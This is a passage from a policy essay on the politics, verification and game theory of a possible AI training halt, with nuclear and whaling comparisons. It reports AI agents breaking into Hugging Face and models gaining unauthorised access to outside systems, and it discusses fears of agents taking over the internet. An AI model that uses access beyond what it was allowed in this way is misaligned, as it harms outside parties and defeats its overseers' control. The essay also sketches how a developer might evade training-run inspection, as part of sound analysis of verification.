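| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

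The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a halt, but it has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Passing a halt may become easier after the midterm elections. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for restrictions are building as the balance of power in Washington shifts. Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Supporters could attach a halt to a larger spending bill, as Congress did with nuclear testing in 1992.

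The companies could in theory agree to a halt among themselves, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. It generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements tend to raise prices and protect the companies involved. A promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic not to train better models might look like such an agreement. Amodei therefore asked the government for a waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety.

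Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before working on safety, which is true of steps it can take alone. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a voluntary halt, but it would be a minor one if Congress ordered the halt, because the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement.

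### How firm is the support?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people can hold these opinions without being willing to give something up for a halt or to change their vote over it.

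Voters have been firmer about data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on 3 November they decided 41 local measures in ten states and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) reports that economists worry the backlash could cut off a critical source of American investment. The campaigns show that people can organise against AI companies and win. But Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found that their complaints are mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A halt on training would do little for these voters if nearby data centres kept running existing models.

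A smaller movement does want a pause. In July protesters marched through San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters, demanding that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, writes that he joined because he admired the precision of this demand, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The demand also suits executives who complain that they cannot stop alone, because they would not have to pause unless their rivals did too.

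The likely losers from a halt are fewer, but they know exactly what they stand to lose. Nvidia needs customers to keep buying chips, and its chief executive sat beside Trump when the companies signed the accord. Builders and lenders have money tied up in unfinished data centres. The nuclear weapons laboratories of the 1950s had a similar advantage over the frightened public, since testing was their daily work and they had direct access to the president.

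Anthropic's flotation on 19 November added another group of people who would lose money if a halt prevented the growth they had paid for. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The new shareholders bought in after the company had warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public interest alongside profit, but investors can still sell their shares or press for new directors.

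So far these shareholders have not punished caution. The shares fell below $83 in the week after the flotation, then rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait and a delay to training. Investors may have decided that such small steps would reassure customers and governments at little cost. Altman seems less confident that public ownership is compatible with safety, and put off OpenAI's flotation until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

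Support for a halt in late 2026 is therefore wide but weak. Australia and Britain could easily defend the whaling ban because most voters liked it and almost nobody at home lost money. An American president defending an AI halt could draw on public unease, but would face opposition from large companies, worried savers and officials who feared China. The coalition looks strong enough to win new safety rules and perhaps a short halt, but not yet strong enough to defend a long one.

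### Would a halt create its own supporters?

A halt could gain defenders once it was in force. Inspectors and safety auditors would owe their jobs to it, and safety researchers would gain time and probably funding. Software companies that had built products on existing models would no longer worry that the next model would make those products useless. Workers who expected a better model to replace them would also have a reason to defend the halt.

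Some AI companies might join them. If a halt kept new competitors from training anything better, the owners of the best existing models could have a protected market. Sacks warned of this, though he was objecting to much weaker rules. The halt would gain rich defenders, but for a bad reason, and they might oppose lifting it even after researchers had solved the safety problem. Their advantage would fade if others could match the leading models within the limit.

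Opposition to a halt could also shrink. Parekh reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. If a halt lasted several years, many specialists in large training runs would find different work, and investors would put their money elsewhere. Safety research might give AI researchers work, as simulation did for nuclear weapons scientists, but it would not replace the profits their employers had expected.

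These supporters would take time to appear, since a new inspectorate might need a year or more to hire its staff. The losses would begin at once, because share prices can fall in a morning. The halt would probably be weakest in its first year or two, before many people had built a career or business around it.

### After a serious accident

An accident could keep a halt in place through that period. Earlier scares changed policy at very different speeds. The fallout scare of 1954 came four years before the first test moratorium, and the Cuban missile crisis came ten months before the test-ban treaty. The American laboratory accidents of 2014 led within months to the three-year pause in funding for some virus research.

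AI has already had a minor version of such a scare. Within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, its employees and rivals had signed a petition, several chief executives had endorsed a slowdown and Trump had hosted the signing of the accord. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law. The incident affected industry leaders' public statements much more than their obligations.

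An accident with many victims would have a stronger effect. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a group of misbehaving agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Furman estimates that losing the whole AI boom would cost the United States, a roughly $31 trillion economy, about $190 billion a year. After one such disaster, it would be much harder to argue that a halt was too expensive.

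A US administration can also act without waiting for Congress. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It restored access within weeks. An emergency halt that rested on one official's order could end just as quickly, especially if the accident that prompted it involved a single company that others could blame, or a Chinese model that made Americans more eager to stay ahead.

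Strong public support for a halt might last a year or two after a disaster, judging by how soon a new policy replaced the virus research pause. If legislators used that time to pass a halt that stayed in force until repealed, it could outlast the public's alarm, as the whaling ban outlasted the arguments of 1982. A halt that needed yearly renewal would come up for its second or third vote just as investors were asking legislators to reopen the market.

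## Could a breach of an AI halt be detected?

Inspectors enforcing a halt triggered by a model's capability would have to establish that a model had reached the trigger, and then that everyone had stopped training better ones. They could check that training had stopped by counting chips and reading electricity meters, but to decide whether a model had reached the trigger, they would have to judge how capable it was. Events in November 2026 showed how hard that judgment is, even when a company invites outsiders in to look.

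### Has a model reached the trigger?

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold much like the trigger for a halt. The threshold is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as substantial but short of a doubling (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

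METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, read the private version and sent staff into the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on test scores, computing and headcount.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's findings, which were based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the figures might differ because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models,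 or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the threshold counts only what AI adds, 80 per cent of an increase from 1 to 1.9 would bring the pace to about 1.7, which is short of doubling. Counting the whole speed-up, or using the upper half of METR's range, could easily put the figure above two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the METR report with Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold.

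Anthropic then published two answers of its own within two days. On 9 November it said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

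Nuclear tests and whale kills leave much less room for argument than the pace of AI research. Seismographs in several countries can record the same nuclear test, and although experts may disagree about a faint tremor, the dispute is about one event at a known time. The pace of AI research is a ratio between two trends, and the result depends on which models, tests and dates are chosen.

The company also holds most of the evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move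 faster. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR had limited power to enforce its requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. An inspectorate with the power to start a halt would need a right of entry that did not depend on staying on good terms with the company.

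In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If crossing that threshold triggered a halt, Anthropic should have stopped training in July on one reading of the evidence, but could have continued until at least November on another.

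These conditions were favourable because Anthropic had let the evaluators in voluntarily and a finding against it would not have shut down its main business. Under a real halt, a company close to the trigger would have much more reason to dispute the tests, and a rival government might suspect that the company had been told to fail or pass them.

It makes sense for inspectors to act on expected progress, because proof may not come until somebody has trained the dangerous model. But a government can reject a forecast without disputing the facts behind it, and better tests may not settle the matter. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason is saturation, which happens when the best models get nearly everything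 right on a test, so their scores no longer show which is more capable.

Disputes like these would probably delay the start of a halt more than they would break one already in force. Governments could avoid them by setting a limit on compute straight away, as Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors would then only have to check whether anyone was training above the limit.

### Following the chips

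Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers this kind of AI development the natural place to apply nuclear inspection methods. The chips are expensive physical objects that need buildings and electricity. Inspectors could track them through four stages.

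Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, record who buys them, and check later that they are where the records say. Missing chips would be an early sign that someone was assembling a hidden cluster. Chips sold before the halt would be harder to trace, because inspectors would have to rely on owners to declare them.

Inspectors would next look for data centres. A large one needs a power supply, cooling equipment and fast connections between its chips. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and electricity companies know how much power each one uses. A site that draws as much power as a small town but has no obvious purpose would attract attention.

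From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, inspectors would need records of what the chips had done. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one task and constantly exchange results, whereas customers' requests are mostly small, separate jobs. Daley suggests that an agreement could require operators to produce logs. Later, specially designed chips could use cryptography to confirm how they had been used without revealing the details of the training.

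Daley imagines a deal in which the United States and China must declare every large training run in advance. Operators would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a jointly run technical body would compare them with lists of chips and with other monitoring. If it found a mismatch, the body could ask to visit. The deal would be less demanding than a halt because each side could keep training as long as it declared its large runs.

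On-site inspection is the last stage. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the optimistic case that if inspectors worked alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, questioned them about their projects and examined the equipment, an unapproved training run would be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That may well be true at a large declared site, but the argument is less reassuring about undeclared sites.

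Uppsala University (2026) has published a design that relies less on visits. It concludes that the inspection systems of past treaties would not be enough for AI, and recommends continuous monitoring, with inspectors going to a site when the data look unusual. Continuous monitoring suits AI better than the few annual visits that American and Soviet negotiators bargained over, because an entire training run could take place between two visits.

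### How small a run could inspectors find?

A rough calculation shows how much hardware it would take to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in a typical training run. The number of chip-days needed to reach the upper limit is therefore:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 29,000

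| Size of run (operations) | Status under the draft treaty | H100 chips needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval needed above this size | 10 | About a month |
| 10²⁴ | Banned above this size | 1,000 | About a month |
| 10²⁷ | Banned | 100,000 | Nearly ten months |

Newer chips are faster, so a secret training run would need fewer of them. A hundred thousand H100s would draw well over 100 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. A thousand would draw between one and two megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes, and electricity records alone would probably not expose them. Inspectors would have to notice that the chips were missing or hear about the project from someone who worked on it.

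A run just over the limit might not matter much at first, because companies had already trained models with far more compute before the halt. But the danger would grow as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over six years. The hardware for a forbidden project that once needed an enormous data centre would then fit in an ordinary building.

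### What would be hard to see?

Research into better methods leaves far less physical evidence than training does. A few people can develop an idea and test it on a small number of chips, and the result may be a page of mathematics or a short piece of code. Scher and colleagues would ban the most dangerous research by law and check for it in several ways, but inspectors could not find it by counting hardware. Models can also become more capable without a new training run. Daley notes that some do so when they use more compute to reason about each question, which a limit on training does not cover.

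A developer could also breach a halt by dividing a training run among several companies or countries, so that each site stayed under the computing limit while the total exceeded it. Inspectors with accurate records from every site could still miss the breach unless someone added the records together. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from the search for hidden clusters. An agreement between only the United States and China would be especially vulnerable, because companies from both countries can rent computers elsewhere.

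A developer could also use permitted chips for forbidden training. If a halt let existing AI services keep running, huge numbers of advanced chips would stay in use in legal data centres. An operator could train on some of them and misreport their use, without building or smuggling anything, so detection would depend more on reliable usage records than on satellite pictures.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that problems like these suggest arms control is the wrong model for AI. Arms-control treaties count weapons and cap their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology that countries compete over by building up chips, factories, talent and energy. The institute is right that AI ability can't be counted the way missiles can, but chips, factories and power supplies can be, which is why a compute limit relies on them.

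### Inspection and espionage

Evidence that reassures a rival may also give it a military advantage. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley recounts their argument, a government will not accept limits unless it can see enough to judge whether its adversary is complying, but that access may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. If any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would also reveal too much, the two sides may find no level of inspection that both can accept, even if both would prefer the limits to an arms race.

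The problem is worst where governments cannot check from a distance and inspectors must enter sites where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large and immobile and have one obvious use, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who enters the plant to find out may also learn trade secrets.

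Daley places AI data centres somewhere between the two. They are as conspicuous as silos, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its shortages are, and how a leading company organises its most valuable work. Anthropic's redactions show this conflict between verification and secrecy on a small scale. The company withheld the evidence that best supported METR's findings from the public because it might have helped competitors.

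Daley then extends the argument. He thinks the problem feeds on itself:

1. A government worries about spying and restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The restrictions leave the other side less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to this uncertainty and demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying.

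Better AI would help inspectors spot a forbidden run, but it would also help them work out secrets from harmless-looking data. For example, a long series of usage reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its machines are. A government handing over data would also have to consider what future AI might extract from it, so better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach.

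Cryptography could considerably weaken Coe and Vaynman's dilemma at declared sites. An article in Lawfare describes methods that let one country run an agreed program on its private data, show another country only the result, and prove that the right program ran on the right data. In principle, a data centre could prove that none of its training runs had exceeded the limit while keeping its designs and customers secret. These methods could not prove that no undeclared site existed.

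Daley wants monitoring systems to have what he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected country can verify for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore everything else. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited tasks, but he considers it unproven that their methods would hold up against a determined government. The methods also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with other information they have.

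### How good does verification have to be?

No monitoring system for AI will catch everything, so its designers have to decide how much it can be allowed to miss. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that good verification means avoiding the kind of worst-case thinking that kept American planners worried about a Soviet first strike throughout the Cold War. On that view, verification only has to be good enough to make the worst case look unlikely to governments.

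They also think that people who write about AI tend to mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspects civilian nuclear programmes inside a country to detect in time whether anyone has diverted enough material to matter for a weapon. In arms-control verification, countries that have agreed on limits check each other. This can be entirely remote, as with the network that detects nuclear tests, or highly intrusive, as it was under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. An AI halt would need both kinds. The United States would have to know what its own companies were doing and then convince China of it, and observing the data centres from outside would not be enough to do that.

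Panda and McKeon see domestic and international politics as the main obstacle to strong verification. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, instead emphasises technology, and attributes nuclear agreements largely to tools that let adversaries check each other's promises. The history of nuclear testing gives both views some support. In 1963 governments banned the tests they could detect from a distance and left out those they could not, as the technological account would predict. Seismic detection has improved greatly since then, which made more agreements possible, but the comprehensive treaty has still not taken effect because it needs ratification by nine more governments, including the United States and China.

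Daley explains "adequate" much as they do. Instruments have measurable limits, he writes, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and opponents of an agreement can present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. Opponents of an AI halt could ask how large a hidden training run inspectors would be sure to find, how quickly they would find it, and what would happen when training methods improved. These questions are fair, but raising them would also be an effective way to defeat a treaty. Daley recommends that independent experts test such objections and publish their conclusions, keeping the methods secret where necessary.

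But the standard for "good enough" may have to be higher for AI. A government that missed one small underground nuclear test in the 1960s risked a modest loss, because both sides had plenty of working weapons. Daley warns that a large enough lead in frontier AI might be lasting and decisive, in which case a single missed training run could matter far more. How good verification must be therefore depends partly on how much a hidden run would gain. Panda and McKeon argue persuasively that governments should not demand certainty, but a nervous government would still need to know which risks are small.

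### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, a specialist in nuclear policy, questioned the comparison in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that nothing in the world of nuclear weapons resembles the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. Gibbons (2026) quotes their objection in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and adds that harm from a released model may come later, from the people who use it.

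The objection is especially strong for detection. Uranium and plutonium are physical materials that inspectors can weigh. A trained model is a set of files that people can copy, so finding the data centre that produced it may not reveal where the copies are. Daley adds that if inspectors discover a forbidden run after the developers have copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for chips than for models, which makes it more useful for a halt on training than for controls on existing models.

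Even so, Panda sees verification as one area where nuclear experience remains useful. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than seeking international frameworks, and also harder. To prepare for verifying a halt, the US government could require American companies to keep usage records and admit inspectors without waiting for an agreement with China. It would learn which methods worked and have results to show when negotiations began. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that much remains to be done, since even a cooperative company decided what the evaluators could publish.

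### Whales, bombs and data centres

| | Commercial whaling | Nuclear testing | A model reaching the trigger | Forbidden training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What others can see** | Ships and carcasses | Radioactive debris and tremors | Test scores and internal company data | Chips, buildings, power use and usage records |
| **How soon** | During the hunt, if anyone is watching | Within minutes for tremors and days for debris, though small tremors may remain unexplained | After weeks or months of study, and experts may still disagree | During a large run at a monitored site; perhaps never at a small hidden one |
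| **Can preparation be hidden?** | Hardly: ships must be fitted out and put to sea | Yes, as the Soviet Union showed in 1961 | Yes: companies test new models privately | Largely, because much of it looks like permitted work |

A nuclear test is over by the time a seismograph records the explosion, but a large training run takes weeks or months. Inspectors with continuous access to usage records might catch a forbidden run in its first days and stop it before anyone had a finished model. Inspectors would lose this advantage if they visited only occasionally or had to give the accused government two months to reply.

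The owners of well-known whaling ships misreported their catches for decades, so relying on visible equipment alone would be risky. Inspectors would face a similar problem under an AI halt that let data centres keep serving customers. They would know where most of the chips were but would have to trust, or test, the owners' account of how the chips were used.

Preparing for a breach is the hardest part to police. To stay ready for atmospheric tests during the 1958–1961 moratorium, a country had to keep remote sites and specialised teams on standby. The United States found this difficult, and the Soviet Union hid its preparations in 1961. A company under an AI halt would already be using the chips, the power supply and many of the engineers it needed to run legal services. It would not have to hide them, and an inspector who accounted for every machine would learn little about how soon the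 company could resume training.

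## What would be gained by leaving an AI halt first?

A government thinking of breaking an AI halt would ask how far it could get before its rivals noticed and responded. Good inspection helps rivals notice sooner, but it doesn't change how much a head start of a given length is worth.

Axios calls the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to the others. In the textbook version, the players choose only once, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The parties to a halt would choose again every month, and any party that broke the halt would face the others' response.

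### How slow can the response be?

A simple model shows when the threat of a response is enough to deter a party from leaving first. It divides time into equal periods and describes each party's situation with five numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | What a party gets in each period while everyone holds back |
| T | What it gets in each period while it alone trains and the others have not responded |
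| P | What it gets in each period once restraint has ended and everyone trains |
| k | How many periods the others take to respond |
| δ (delta) | How much the party values the next period compared with this one, from 0 to 1 |

The model assumes that T > R > P, so a party would most like to train alone, but would prefer a shared halt to a race. The delay k is the time the others need to notice the breach, agree on what happened and restart their own training. The model also assumes that once they respond, the halt is over for good.

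A party that never leaves gets R in every period. Discounted, that is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R ÷ (1 − δ). A party that leaves gets T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ] ÷ (1 − δ). Holding back pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives:

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a party gains per period by training alone, and the bottom is what it loses per period when the others respond. The left-hand side shrinks as the delay grows, because a party gives less weight to a later punishment.

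Suppose R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, so that holding back for ever is worth 30. If T = 5, the fraction is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, a party does better to hold back as long as the others would respond to its leaving within six periods. Leaving would be worth about 28.7 if they took six periods to respond and 30.9 if they took seven.

If T = 21, the fraction is 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9, and restraint can last only if the others respond within one period. Even then, leaving and staying are both worth 30. If the others took two periods to respond, leaving would be worth 48.

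| T | (T − R) ÷ (T − P) | Longest delay that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 10 periods |
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 9 | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| 21 | 0.90 | 1 period |
| 41 | 0.95 | None |

If each period lasts three months, inspectors and governments have a year and a half to respond when T = 5, which seems like enough time, but only three months when T = 21. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying a single company that had invited them in. An inspection that long would use up nearly all of the three months before any government had decided what to do.

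Impatience makes restraint harder to sustain. With T = 5 and δ = 0.8, the longest tolerable delay falls from six periods to three. A government might discount the future that heavily if it faced an election or expected the halt to collapse soon anyway.

### If an early lead lasts

The threat of a response deters parties from breaking the halt because a party that breaks it eventually loses its advantage. Suppose instead that this party keeps part of its lead and gets 2 per period after the others respond, rather than 1. With T = 5 and δ = 0.9, it then gains by leaving if the response takes more than three periods, rather than more than six. If it gets 3 or more, it does at least as well after the response as under the halt, so any delay makes leaving worthwhile.

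Some people expect a lead in AI to be that valuable. In an essay for Lawfare, two opponents of an AI race acknowledge that the winner might gain "absolute, unassailable military dominance", and that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. The prospect of a rival resuming training a year later would hardly deter a government that believed this. The Soviet tests of 1961 brought a much smaller advantage, which Kennedy thought the United States could offset by testing too.

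A head start in AI does not have to be permanent. A rival three months behind on the same path reaches each stage three months later, even if AI is speeding up both sides' research. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those three months to hold the rival back, perhaps by sabotaging the rival's computers or by gaining enough of a military advantage to dictate terms.

Leads in AI have so far lasted but have not been decisive. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, although America has far more computing power. He says China has kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

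Rivals could not use distillation to catch up with a developer that secretly broke the halt, because that developer would not let outsiders query its hidden model. They would also have no published results to copy. A hidden training run could therefore produce a longer lead than an open race does, which makes the recent record less reassuring.

### If both sides fear the training itself

The model so far treats training alone as a prize. But the party that breaks the halt also runs the risk that its own model will escape its control. Suppose that training alone is worth 5 per period if it goes well and −15 if it ends in disaster. If q is the probability of disaster, a breach is worth on average:

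5(1 − q) − 15q = 5 − 20q

This falls below 3, the value of holding back, once q exceeds 10 per cent. With a prize of 21, q would have to exceed 50 per cent. Both thresholds would be lower if a disaster also destroyed everything the party hoped to get later.

Some of the people building these systems already think the danger is of this kind. Axios reports that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that controlling AI requires time more than chips or money, and that the United States and China can help create that time together.

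If both governments shared this fear, T would be below R and neither would want to leave first. Each would still want to resume training if it expected the other to, because by staying in the halt it would face the danger anyway and also fall behind. Game theorists call this an assurance problem.

The worse it is to hold back alone, the surer a government needs to be that the other side will hold back too. Suppose holding back together is worth 3 to a government, training alone 2, training together 1 and holding back alone 0. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 3p and training is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the government should hold back if p is at least one half. If holding back alone is worth −4 instead of 0, p must be at least 83 per cent.

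Inspectors can raise p by showing that the other side's data centres are doing only permitted work. A government can also become more confident if it learns that its rival is afraid of the danger from AI, and so has little reason to cheat. Beliefs about the risk therefore matter as much as inspection, and experiments that convinced scientists in both countries of the danger might help a halt as much as another hundred inspectors would.

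Neither government has shown that sort of fear in public, judging by their responses to Amodei's essay. Another OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

Fear could also fade during the halt. If safety researchers cut the perceived chance of disaster from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the average value of a breach in the first example would rise from 1 to 4, which is more than the 3 from holding back. The halt would then be most tempting to break just as it was achieving its purpose, so the parties have a strong reason to agree in advance how they would lift it.

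### What AI companies did on their own

Anthropic once promised to pause if necessary, regardless of what its rivals did. Under the first version of its safety policy, published in 2023, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

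Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy adds that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

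In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
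- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had moved slowly.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had described security good enough to stop the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay development. The first applies if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

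These promises fit the model well. Anthropic will hold back if nobody can overtake it or if everyone else is also being careful, but a single careless rival releases it from the second promise. It also gave up its unconditional promise before any competitor had exploited a pause, so a restraint can end merely because one party expects the others not to share it.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter post about the change, reports that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and raises the question of why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. The company announced the change openly, before reaching the levels it thought it could not handle. But its board could approve the change without anyone else's consent, so the promise was easy to withdraw once it threatened to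 become expensive. In June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

Companies did stop some training that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that smaller-scale training continued and that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

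The company said the extra security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity being monitored. It had strong reasons of its own to accept this, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits or regulation. Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

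Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that the company similarly paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks, after its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. By the end of August, the company had resumed most of this training, but some exercises remained paused for manual review.

These pauses are encouraging evidence that a company can stop for a few weeks without ruin. They are weak evidence about whether it could stop for a year, because both companies kept other work going and neither had to pause while its main rival advanced without interruption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit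 on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step and told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

### How soon could a party break out?

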